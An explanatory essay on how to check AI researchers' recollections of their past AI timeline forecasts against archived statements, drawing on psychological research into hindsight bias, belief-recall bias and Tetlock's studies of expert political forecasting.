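# Checking AI researchers' accounts of their past views against what they wrote at the time

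## What is being checked when a researcher says "I used to think"?

AI researchers often describe what they once believed about when advanced AI would arrive, what language models would be able to do, or how hard alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want) would be. A retrospective account is a present-day statement of this kind about what a person or their group believed earlier. Many of the same people also wrote or spoke about these questions at the time. An archived statement is a post, comment, paper, forecast, email or recording from that time whose date can be established. Readers can compare it with the later account to see how well the two agree.

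Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (reprinted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). In 2015, at a Royal Society meeting, a New Yorker reporter standing nearby heard Hinton say that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015).

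The two statements roughly agree. In 2015, Hinton named 2070 as the earliest date, which was 55 years off, so the recollection fits only because it includes the words "or even longer". Counted from 2023, 2070 was 47 years off, which is well within the range. Hinton made a third statement between these two, in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews. Ford (2018) asked him when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person does, and Hinton saw a reasonable probability of it happening "somewhere between 10 and 100 years" from then.

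Readers use accounts like this one to judge a forecaster's track record and to learn what kind of evidence changes an expert's mind. Both uses depend on what the person originally believed. By March 2023 Hinton thought that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. Moving to that view from "no sooner than 2070" is a large change whose cause deserves a close look, but moving to it from "10 to 100 years" is a much smaller one, since that range already included 20 years.

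### The vocabulary of AI forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist. Careful forecasters give it as a probability distribution over years, which they reduce to one year in conversation. That year may be the median, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will exist, or the mode, which is the most likely year. The two can differ by years when a forecaster puts a lot of probability on late dates.

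When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, for example, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had 2031. Both figures come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario. Lifland explained the choice of 2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. That median had since moved later, he said, but basically the whole team still saw the scenario's timing as close to the mode.

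AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Ford proposed "an AI that can reason in a general way, like a human" to Hinton, who accepted it. Kokotajlo and Lifland now set a higher bar, a system at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI, another common milestone, means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. A recollection about one milestone can look wrong only because the archived forecast was about another.

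### Four kinds of claim

"I used to think" can introduce a number, a ranking of possibilities, an argument, or the reason for a change of mind.

Numbers are the easiest to check. The reader needs a dated record of the same quantity for the same milestone. Kokotajlo wrote in January 2025, "I still have 2027 as my median year for AGI," and in February gave 2028. If Kokotajlo recalls years from now that the median stood at 2027 until early 2025, a reader can check that against these two statements in a minute.

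Older numbers are messier. For 2018 the AI Futures Project post has only a 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave, on the forecasting site Metaculus, to machines reaching parity with humans by 2040. The post converts this to "maybe something like 2070 median", which is a guess about the rest of the distribution. The entry for August 2021, a median of 2029, rests on a sentence that begins "When I wrote this story", and Kokotajlo wrote that sentence in December 2022. It is a retrospective account in a list that otherwise looks like an archive. (It may well be right. It just can't serve as independent confirmation of what Kokotajlo remembers.)

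A ranking puts possibilities in order without attaching probabilities to them. In 2018, Hinton told Ford that nuclear war and a lethal virus that a disgruntled graduate student might make were much bigger existential threats than AI. Hinton said people should worry about those, and "not ultra-intelligent systems". If Hinton now claimed to have always ranked AI first, this passage would refute the claim. But it could not confirm or refute a claim to have given AI a 1% or 10% chance of ending humanity. It also leaves out any threats that Ford and Hinton did not discuss.

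Checking an argument requires interpretation. The economist Joshua Gans was in the room in 2016 when Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and he found the reasoning compelling. Almost ten years later, with radiologists thriving, Gans worried that *Prediction Machines*, a book he and his co-authors wrote after the talk, had just repeated it. He found a whole subsection on Hinton's statement, which listed five roles in medical imaging that would stay with humans in the short and medium term. Gans was relieved, and he was partly right to be, since the passage does show doubt about Hinton's advice. But it doesn't forecast that radiologists would do well, because it left open whether they or other specialists would fill the five roles. Two fair-minded readers could score this passage differently, which would be very unlikely if they were checking a forecast's median year.

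Reasons are the hardest thing to check. The medians in Lifland's entries in the same post survive because someone had written them down, but Lifland is unusually frank about not fully remembering why they changed. The median had moved to 2038 by January 2024, and Lifland writes, "I forget exactly why I updated toward shorter timelines," before suggesting that progress had probably been faster than expected, with GPT-4 as an example. Lifland has also forgotten why the median moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks that spending time around people with shorter timelines was part of it.

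A reason written down at the time is still only a person's theory of what changed their mind. When Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he gave as the main reason an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. In the next sentence he added that the argument was probably convincing only because events such as a slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had already shaped his intuitions. The person best placed to know thus gave two possible causes on the same day. An archive can still rule out some reasons, because a cause has to come before its effect. If someone credits GPT-4, released in March 2023, for a shift that already appears in their posts from 2021, they have the reason wrong.

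### Belief, statement and interpretation

What someone believed, what they said, and what others took them to mean can differ, and an archive of their words records only what they said. The radiology forecast is a good example.

Nobody disputes that in 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most (Fortune, 2026). Listeners took this as a forecast that the profession would disappear. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, checked that forecast at the Mayo Clinic, where the radiology staff had grown 55% since 2016, to more than 400. Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis but hadn't made that clear, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

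There is some evidence that Hinton believed this in 2016. In the 2018 interview with Ford, he expected neural networks to become much better than people at interpreting medical images while remaining a lot worse at reasoning about them. That puts the narrow view in print seven years before the email, though still two years after the talk. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said that his picture of a radiologist came from a former student who took a job interpreting scans and never talked to patients. The 2016 advice makes sense if reading scans is the whole job, because a machine that reads scans would then end the job. But this also means that the audience did not misunderstand him very much. Even if his belief about the technology was narrow, as it may have been, he apparently meant what he seemed to be saying about the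 profession.

In the same 2026 interview, Hinton said he had not thought of the forecast as a public statement, since "It was just a lecture at a hospital." Gans remembers Hinton on a stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and links to a video. Mukherjee (2017) reports in *AI versus MD* that Hinton also repeated the forecast to a magazine writer and added, "I said this at a hospital. It did not go down too well." So there probably was a hospital lecture, but Hinton's recollection leaves out at least two other occasions, both public.

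Readers can also misinterpret a statement that was clear enough. In its post, the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers treated *AI 2027* as a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, although its authors had stressed their uncertainty, and that some then compared the old mode with a new median. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 suggests a slip of more than three years, but the median had moved by about two and a half. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, which is a fair point in the newspapers' favour.

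### Hindsight bias and belief-recall bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more expected than it was. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s and now divide it into three components, which *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with everyday phrases. The first is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"), in which people remember their forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. The other two are an impression of inevitability ("It had to happen") and an impression of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen").

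Groß and Bayen (2021) explain in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* that memory distortion, foreseeability and inevitability can occur separately. Someone might say that ChatGPT was bound to come but that they never saw it coming, which is high inevitability with low foreseeability. Archived statements are most useful for checking memory distortion, because an old forecast can be compared directly with the remembered one. They are useful for checking foreseeability to the extent that people write down what they foresee. They provide almost no evidence about inevitability, which is a claim about the world and not about what anyone thought.

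The bias can also run in the opposite direction from "I knew it all along". Groß and Bayen describe studies in which people rated a bad outcome as less foreseeable afterwards, perhaps to avoid blaming themselves, though the evidence on such motives is mixed. This matters for AI because some researchers now regret part of their work. Hinton expressed regret in the same 2023 interview in which he recalled thinking that the danger was far off. A sceptic could see a motive for misremembering, but the 2015 remark supports his account.

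In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) point to two practical problems. People who believe they knew the outcome all along may find nothing wrong with their old analysis, and so see no reason to think differently next time. People who judge someone else's decision after the fact tend to see its consequences as more foreseeable than they were. The second problem affects whoever is doing the checking, because a reader who knows how good language models became can easily be too hard on a cautious forecast from 2019.

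Belief-recall bias is the tendency to remember a past belief as closer to one's present belief than it was. It can occur whenever someone changes their mind, even if the outcome is still unknown. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI was 2060 in 2018 and is 2032 now, but the forecaster remembers the old median as 2045. The memory has shifted towards the forecaster's current view, even though AGI has not arrived. Most forecasts of AGI and transformative AI are also unresolved, so belief-recall bias is often a more relevant worry for them than bias from knowing the outcome.

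Hinton's figures happen to fit the pattern. The 2015 statement put AI at least 55 years away, the 2023 view was 20 years or less, and the remembered view of 30 to 50 years "or even longer" falls mostly in between. I<br>

t would be rash to diagnose the bias from that. Hinton may have held an intermediate view at some point between 2015 and 2023, which the wide range given to Ford allows. The milestones differ as well: "A.I." in 2015, a two-hour conversation in 2018, machines smarter than people in 2023.

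Some AI forecasts can be checked against results. Epoch AI, a research group, looked back at forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster benchmark gains. If the two expectations are linked in people's minds, a surprising benchmark result could change when someone expects human-level AI, and both biases could then act on the same memory.

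### What evidence exists

The general evidence on memory for past beliefs comes from experiments and panel surveys on subjects other than AI. Panel surveys question the same people again after months or years. For AI researchers there are only case comparisons like the ones above, and no controlled studies. This is a serious limitation because experiments can separate bias from ordinary forgetting. Bernstein and colleagues describe experiments in which participants never learn the answers to some questions. Their memory errors on those questions go randomly towards and away from the truth, which gives experimenters a baseline for detecting bias on the other questions. There is no such baseline for a single researcher's misremembered median, so we can't tell whether the error came from bias or forgetting.

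A mismatch between a researcher's recollection and what they wrote at the time does not alone show dishonesty. People show hindsight bias even when experimenters warn them about it and ask them to avoid it, so a sincere and careful person can still give an inaccurate account. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because people tend to look up the old statements of researchers who are famous or whose recollections already sound wrong.

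## How well do people remember what they used to believe?

Psychologists test how well people remember their past beliefs by recording their answers to a set of questions, waiting weeks or years, and then asking the same people what they first answered. Most people get some of their old answers wrong. The important question for retrospective accounts is whether these errors tend in one direction.

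### Forecasts of Nixon's 1972 trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remember their past beliefs, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students at two Israeli universities read fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme, and gave each a probability from 0 to 100%. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow.

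Some classes took that test about two weeks after making their forecasts, and others after three to six months. The students filled in the same questionnaire again and were told to give the same probabilities as before. If they had forgotten a probability, they were to give the one they would have chosen before the trip. They then marked which outcomes they thought had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as showing the bias if more of the student's errors went in the direction of hindsight than against it. If students had forgotten at random, about half would have met this test. For events that students believed had happened, the share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, it was 64% after two weeks and 51% after three to six months.

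The 84% figure also appears in a chapter on hindsight by Richards Heuer, which the CIA (1999) published for intelligence analysts. Heuer adds that the bias grew with time both for events that happened and for events that did not, but the original report contradicts this for events that did not happen. The rise from 67% to 84% is also less certain than it looks, because it falls just short of significance on a two-sided test and the students who waited longer were mostly in different classes from those who waited less.

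The weak result for non-events was unexpected. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people pay less attention when something fails to happen, so it changes their thinking less. They also point out that Nixon's trips produced less than many observers had hoped, and some students may have correctly remembered being surprised by that. The difference between events and non-events could matter for AI, because the release of ChatGPT was hard to miss, but a forecaster doesn't learn on any particular day that a predicted breakthrough isn't coming.

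These percentages show how common the bias was but not how large. For that, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities. For events that students believed had happened, the line is 54 + 0.37 × the original probability, so an outcome that had seemed 20% likely before the trip came back as about 61%. For events they believed had not happened, the line is 7 + 0.63 × the original, and an outcome at 80% came back as about 57%. (Some points on the graph rest on five or fewer judgments, so these figures are rough.)

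The students therefore remembered the year as less surprising than it had been. By their own account, 10% of the outcomes they had called impossible happened, yet hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had come true. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this makes it harder to learn from experience. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare better for 50% events, and will still be unprepared for the next 30% event.

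To check whether writing a forecast down protects the memory of it, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have said before the trips. These students' reconstructions leaned towards the outcome about as often as the memories of students who had made forecasts. The comparison is a bit crude, because it had to use other students' median forecasts as the baseline, but it gives no sign that filling in a questionnaire once helps people remember their forecasts much better.

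### Measuring how far a memory has moved

Errors are easier to compare across studies as a recall shift. This is the distance that a remembered value has moved from the recorded one, as a fraction of the whole distance to the present belief or the known outcome:

recall shift = (remembered − recorded) / (present belief or outcome − recorded)

An accurate memory has a shift of zero. A shift of 100% means that the person has given their present belief, or the right answer, as their old one. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, use the example of how many muscles people use for talking. The answer is 72, so someone who guessed 30 and later remembers guessing 40 has a shift of 10/42, or 24%. For the forecaster imagined earlier, whose median moved from 2060 to 2032 but who remembers 2045, the shift is 15/28, or 54%. The shift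 is negative if the memory has moved away from the present view. If the same forecaster remembers 2070, for example, the shift is −36%.

Kaida and Kaida gave 63 people either 20 or 50 questions of this kind, had them learn the right answers, and three and a half hours later asked them to recall their first guesses. Their memories shifted towards the right answers more than away from them, and the shift was larger among people who had learned 50 answers. This was a pilot study, and the effect sizes in the paper are far too large to fit its test statistics, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If the result holds, people who have absorbed a great deal of new information since making a forecast should remember that forecast less well, and this group includes most people who have worked on AI for the last five years.

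### Changing a belief when nothing has happened

People can misremember their old views even when they haven't learned how events turned out. In 1973 the psychologists Goethals and Reckman reported an experiment in which high school students gave their opinions on issues including bussing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. According to the psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students came back a couple of weeks later for discussions in groups that were all for or all against bussing. Each group contained an accomplice of the experimenters, who argued persuasively for the other side.

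The students moved towards the accomplice's position and misremembered their earlier opinions. Those who had opposed bussing remembered being much more in favour of it than they had been, and those who had supported it remembered opposing it. They also said that the discussion had not really changed their minds. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their earlier opinions correctly, so two weeks was not long enough to forget them, and memories went wrong only where opinions had changed.

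Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, ran a similar experiment with written arguments and report enough numbers to calculate a recall shift. At the start of a semester, American psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 to 9. Wolfe and Williams invited back only those with fairly strong beliefs (ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them were randomly assigned to read a text of about 1,900 words presenting research that either supported or opposed their belief. After some comprehension tests, they rated their current belief. The experimenter then took that sheet away and asked them to circle the answer they had given at the start of the semester.

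A second experiment used nearly the same procedure, with 117 students and a gap of six to ten weeks. In the table, 1 is the strongest belief on either side and 5 is "unsure".

| Group | Recorded belief | Belief after reading | Remembered belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text against own view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text for own view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, text against own view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
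| Experiment 2, text for own view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read a text against their view became much less sure of it, and they remembered having been less sure all along. Going by the averages, the belief they remembered was about 75% of the way from their old belief to their new one in both experiments.

That figure is probably a little too high. People selected for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones next time regardless, and the students who read a text on their own side did drift towards the middle. Subtracting their drift from both the belief change and the memory error leaves a memory error that is 68% of the belief change in the first experiment and 62% in the second. So roughly two-thirds is a fairer estimate of how much of a change in belief also appears in the memory of the old belief. This estimate applies to students' beliefs about spanking over a couple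 of months.

Wolfe and Williams also tested whether understanding the text helped students remember their old belief. They measured how well students could recognise sentences from the text, answer questions about it and list the evidence on both sides. None of these scores was significantly related to how accurately students remembered. This can't rule out a small benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that people who follow an argument closely will also notice how much it has changed their beliefs.

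### Memories of the pandemic

The most extensive evidence comes from four studies by Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), published in Nature as *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*. In the first, the researchers resurveyed 1,644 German adults who had answered a survey in summer 2020 or the following winter. In late 2022, these people rated their current views on a scale from 1 to 7, for example how likely they were to catch the virus, and tried to recall their earlier answers. To help them remember, the researchers described the situation at the time of the first survey and showed them a chart of case numbers.

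The analysis used a regression to estimate how much weight the present view and the old view each carry in a person's recollection. If two people gave the same risk rating in 2020 but differ by one point now, the weight on the present view is how far apart we should expect their recollections to be. The weight on the old view is the expected gap in recollections between two people who agree now but differed by one point in 2020. With perfect memory, the present view would have a weight of 0 and the old view a weight of 1.

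For the risk of infection, the present view had a weight of 0.74 and the old view had a weight of 0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. The model allowed both weights to vary with people's vaccination status and with how strongly they identified with it, so these figures describe a baseline case, not the average German. The 95% interval for the weight on the old view is also wide, from about −0.25 to 0.57, so recollections may have reflected a fair amount of real memory. Still, the study shows that recollections followed present views closely, on questions about trust and behaviour as well as risk.

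One of the referees for Nature suspected that people were not recalling anything and were just expressing how content they felt. In reply, as the journal's *Peer Review File* records, Sprengholz and colleagues repeated the analysis while adjusting for past and present life satisfaction, along with income, education and a short reasoning test. The pattern stayed the same. (Memories of life satisfaction itself depended almost entirely on how satisfied people were when asked.)

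#### Identity and the direction of the error

What people remembered also depended on how strongly they identified with their choice about vaccination. On average, vaccinated people remembered rating their risk of infection at 4.30, when they had rated it at 3.68. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated, for example by agreeing that they were proud of it, the more they overestimated their earlier rating. Among unvaccinated people, by contrast, those who identified most with their choice remembered the lowest risk.

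So two groups recalling the same months made opposite errors, and each group's error made its later choice look more sensible. People with more biased memories also tended to hold more extreme opinions of how politicians had handled the pandemic, although the correlation was modest (0.24). Sprengholz and colleagues do not claim to know whether a strong identity distorts memory or a distorted memory strengthens the identity.

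Their fourth study is relevant to claims about what "everyone" used to think. In spring 2023, 5,121 people in ten countries estimated how an earlier sample from their own country had answered a survey in March and April 2020. In every country, most people overestimated how many had expected to catch the virus. In eight of the ten, most underestimated how many had thought it could be serious. This is better evidence that people misjudge past public opinion than that they forget their own views, because the participants were guessing other people's answers. When the researchers checked this method against their German data, individual memories explained only a few percent of the variation in such guesses, as a referee pointed out.

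#### Remembering work at home

Stroom (2025), in *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, used a similar regression on a subject people ought to know well. In June 2020, 772 Dutch people working from home rated their productivity, their stress and three other aspects of their lives. About five months later they rated all five again and recalled their June scores. In predicting the recalled productivity score, the present score had a weight of 0.49 and the actual June score 0.32. For stress, the weights were 0.67 and 0.16.

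The average of people's remembered productivity was still about right. Productivity had hardly changed overall between the two surveys, so memories could shift towards present productivity without moving the average much. An average can be accurate even when many individual memories are wrong, so it isn't a reliable measure of how well a group remembers.

Stroom also reports that, across the five scales, the remembered June scores correlated with the real ones at 0.46 to 0.63. The scores people gave in the second survey for how they were doing at the time correlated with the real June scores at 0.42 to 0.59. Remembered scores were therefore only slightly better than current ones for estimating how someone had felt in June.

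Stroom is more optimistic about remembered trends. People who underrated their June stress in hindsight tended to underrate their March stress too, so Stroom argues that they could still be right about the change between the two months. But nobody had surveyed them in March, so this compares one recollection with another. Remembered trends could also be wrong where there was a record. The median stress score was 3.71 in June and 3.64 in the second survey, not a significant change. By then people remembered the June score as 3.43, so they remembered a rise that had not happened.

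### Warnings and rewards

Warnings failed to correct hindsight bias, even when, as Heuer reports, psychologists told people about earlier results. This is some evidence that biased memory is not mostly carelessness, which a warning or a small payment might fix. Heuer suggests that analysts ask themselves whether the opposite outcome would have surprised them, but says only that this may help.

In their second study, Sprengholz and colleagues tested two ways to improve recall, asking 3,105 Germans and Austrians to remember their views from thirteen months before. They told one group about other people's memory errors. Another group could earn extra entries in a draw for 100 euros by remembering accurately. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who got neither, although both spent longer on the task.

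The statistical tests could not rule out that warnings and rewards have effects large enough to matter. The warning was also rather odd. Participants guessed how many people in another study had underestimated their old ratings, then saw a figure that the researchers had varied at random between 10% and 90%. Someone who saw 10% could reasonably have concluded that there was little to worry about. Two referees doubted that the reward, a small chance of winning a single prize, would motivate anyone.

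This criticism led to another experiment, in which the expected payment was about 200 times larger. In July 2023, 906 vaccinated Germans recalled their views from two years earlier. Half of them could each win 25 euros, and their chance of winning rose the closer one randomly chosen answer came to their original one. The reward helped this time, but most of the bias remained. People without the reward remembered rating their infection risk about 1.6 points higher than they actually had on the seven-point scale, and the reward reduced that error by about 0.4 points. Across all six questions, it also made recalled answers depend a little more on the original ones, raising the weight on the original answer by 0.08.

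Sprengholz and colleagues see this as evidence that the bias is partly motivated, meaning that people remember what suits them unless they have a reason to try harder. To support this, they report that the reward had no significant benefit on a neutral question, which asked what time of day people had taken the first survey. But the reward raised the weight on the true answer to that question by 0.09, about as much as on the pandemic questions, and the result narrowly missed significance. The study was much more likely to detect an effect on the pandemic questions because it asked six of them and only one neutral question. The money may have helped people remember in general, which would make the comparison weaker evidence of a motivated bias.

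### "I always thought so" and "I used to be completely wrong"

In the examples so far, people have typically underestimated how much they had changed. The psychologist Michael Ross published a theory in 1989 that explains this error and also predicts the opposite one. As Wolfe and Williams summarise it, people rarely retrieve an old attitude directly. They start from what they think now, then apply an assumption about whether their view on that subject would have changed. If they assume it has been stable, they remember an attitude close to their present one. This works well when the attitude really has been stable, but it misled the students who had just listened to a persuasive accomplice.

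People who assume they have changed adjust away from their present view when they recall an earlier one, and may adjust too far. Ross and Michael Conway showed this in 1984 with a course on study skills. Students rated their skills, and then some took the course while others went on a waiting list. The course did not improve grades, but the students who took it later remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them, which made the course look successful. Those on the waiting list made no such systematic error.

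People in the newer studies may have made the same mistake. Stroom's workers remembered their June stress as lower than both their June score and their later one, so their memories had not just moved towards the present. In the experiment with the 25-euro reward, the 1.6-point error is an estimate for someone whose old and new ratings were the same, so even a person who had not become less worried remembered more worry than they had reported. Both errors would make sense if people believed that 2020 and 2021 must have felt very different, but neither study's participants were asked about this.

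According to this theory, an AI researcher who says "I've been saying this for twenty years" is assuming stability, so any error is likely to make their old view sound too much like their present one. A researcher who describes a conversion, in which one model or paper changed everything, may make their former self sound more dismissive than they were. Geoffrey Hinton's account is of this second type, but it does not show the predicted exaggeration. If he misremembered at all, his error makes the change look smaller.

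The theory can explain any error if we choose the person's assumption afterwards. According to *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, Ross accepted that these assumptions apply only under some conditions but did not explore what those conditions are. The fair way to use the theory is to predict the error from how someone tells the story before looking at the archive.

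### What carries over to AI researchers

The finding that applies best to AI researchers is that people remember their past views worst when they have changed their minds, because many AI researchers have changed theirs a great deal. The time spans are also less favourable, since retrospective accounts of AI often reach back ten years or more, while the longest gap in these studies was about two and a half years. The estimates of the bias's size apply less well. It would be a mistake to take a researcher's remembered median and subtract two-thirds of the change. In the Nixon study, a third of the students did not show the bias after two weeks, even for events that had happened, and an average is little help in identifying which individuals remember well.

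Researchers also have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of their students may have had no real opinion on spanking before they filled out the questionnaire, which would leave them little to remember. Someone who has defended a timeline in print and in arguments with colleagues has a much firmer belief to recall. Kaida and Kaida mention earlier experiments in which people showed less hindsight bias if they had given reasons for their first answers, and researchers often publish their reasons. But understanding the material did not help Wolfe and Williams's students, so knowing a lot about AI may not help either. Philip Tetlock's work with political experts tests the effect of expertise more directly.

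Researchers can also look things up, which none of the participants could do. Checking an account against old posts usually makes it more accurate, but the account is then no longer a test of memory. Researchers have more at stake than 25 euros, since anyone can find an old post and quote it back at them. This should encourage care, at least among those who expect readers to check. But they also benefit from appearing to have been right early, which discourages care.

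The identity results may be the most relevant and the hardest to apply. Some researchers have become known for warning about AI and others for playing down the danger. If they are like the vaccinated and unvaccinated Germans, the two groups should misremember the same period in opposite directions, each in a way that makes its present position seem to follow naturally from its earlier beliefs. Nobody has tested this. A test would have to ask both groups to recall survey answers they gave before their views were so far apart.

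## Do experts remember their own forecasts any better?

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from people who study politics for a living and comparing them with what happened. His 2005 book on the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, is best known for how badly the experts did, but Tetlock also went back to some of them after the events and asked what they had predicted. This makes the project a useful test of whether experts remember their forecasts better than other people do.

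### How the forecasts worked

The typical participant had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience, as Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Each question listed three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 3 is equivalent to a probability of 30%.

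Tetlock wanted questions that left little room for argument afterwards. In an interview with Van Nuys (2005), *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, he said he would ask something anyone could later look up, such as whether government debt would stay within five points of its current share of GDP, rather than where events in Poland were heading. Most of the questions resolved within one, three or five years.

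The experts did somewhat better than chance and much better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than a simple rule that nothing would change. They also forecast about as well outside their own field as inside it. (*Expert Political Judgment* has a reputation for showing that experts know nothing. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses some of the same data, complains that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly they did.)

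### Remembering the end of Soviet communism

In 1988 Tetlock asked experts for the probability that the Soviet Communist Party's monopoly on power would end within five years. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. In 1992 and 1993 Tetlock reminded the experts of the question and asked them to recall their answers. On average, they remembered a probability 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given. One expert had said 20% and remembered 70%. Tetlock describes this in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, and Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* reproduces the passage.

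The recall shift depends on the expert's original forecast. A 31-point error is a shift of 34% for someone who had said 10%, and 52% for someone who had said 40%. The expert who went from 20% to 70% had a shift of 63%. The students who forecast Nixon's trips did no better. Going by the line fitted to their answers, within six months they remembered giving about 58% to an event they had put at 10%, whereas the experts had four or five years to forget. Expertise may therefore have helped a little, but the events were too different for a close comparison.

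Ordinary forgetting could also explain some of the 31 points. An expert who had forgotten the forecast and guessed at random would say 50% on average, which is far too high if the original forecast was 10%. The collapse of the Soviet Union was probably the most dramatic event in the project, so it may have produced larger errors than a question about government debt would.

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate. This makes forgetting alone a less likely explanation, since it would not obviously distort the two memories in opposite directions. If AI researchers misremember in the same way, their accounts of what the other side used to believe need even more checking than their accounts of their own past views.

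### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought into hedgehogs and foxes, names taken from a line of Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous. Hedgehogs apply one large theory or ideology to almost every question. Foxes draw on many smaller ideas, some of them in conflict, and distrust grand theories. The foxes forecast better. They also showed less hindsight bias, as both Collins and LeCompte report, and were more aware that they might have it.

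The two groups also differed in how much they changed their minds. If someone has said how likely an outcome is if their theory is right and how likely it is if the theory is wrong, Bayes' theorem gives how much the outcome should change their confidence in the theory. When the outcome counted against their theory, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19%. When the outcome supported it, foxes changed theirs by 60% and hedgehogs by 80%.

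Suppose that an expert is 80% confident in a theory under which some event has a 10% chance, while rival theories give it 50%. If the event happens, confidence in the theory should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 44%.

That is a drop of 36 points, compared with about 21 for a typical fox and about 7 for a typical hedgehog. If the expert misremembers the 10% as 40%, the same formula gives 76%, a drop of less than 4 points. The memory error therefore matters even to someone who has no interest in scoring forecasts, because an expert who makes it can follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still learn almost nothing.

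Tetlock told Van Nuys that hedgehogs also seem to be somewhat more famous, because the media like exciting predictions. If so, the experts whose recollections reach the most readers would tend to remember less accurately. But both tendencies are too loose to show that a particular well-known AI researcher is a hedgehog or has a bad memory.

When Tetlock had experts work through scenarios based on conditions at the time of their forecasts, their remembered forecasts moved part of the way back to the real ones. LeCompte reports this for both hedgehogs and foxes. The result is an encouraging exception, since Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show less of it. But working through scenarios can also inflate probabilities. In a related exercise about whether Canada would break up,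 the experts' probabilities for the separate possibilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

### Defending a forecast and misremembering it

Experts who remembered a failed forecast correctly often had a reason why it should not count against them. Tetlock calls these reasons belief system defences. He wrote about them in a 1998 paper with the subtitle "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", and LeCompte lists the seven that appear in the book:

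- The test of the forecast was unfair.
- An unlikely shock from outside upset everything.
- It nearly happened.
- It will still happen, only later.
- Nobody can predict such things.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

In the Van Nuys interview, Tetlock's examples of the timing defence include experts who had predicted the end of Canada or of the Castro regime in Cuba, and the forecast that the Dow Jones share index would reach 36,000. He warned against dismissing this defence as mere rationalisation, since some of these predictions would eventually come true. The Dow did pass 36,000, in November 2021. But a forecast with a date attached also makes a claim about the date, and someone who bought shares because of the Dow forecast would have cared about the timing.

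Defending a forecast in this way is different from misremembering it. Suppose an expert in 1990 gave an 80% chance that Canada would break up within ten years. If the expert now says "I gave it 80%, and I was early", they remember the forecast correctly and are arguing about what it was worth. If they say "I only gave it 30%", they misremember it, and the 1990 questionnaire shows the error. Geoffrey Hinton used a timing defence when he said he was wrong about the timing of AI in radiology but not the direction, and in doing so he conceded what he had said.

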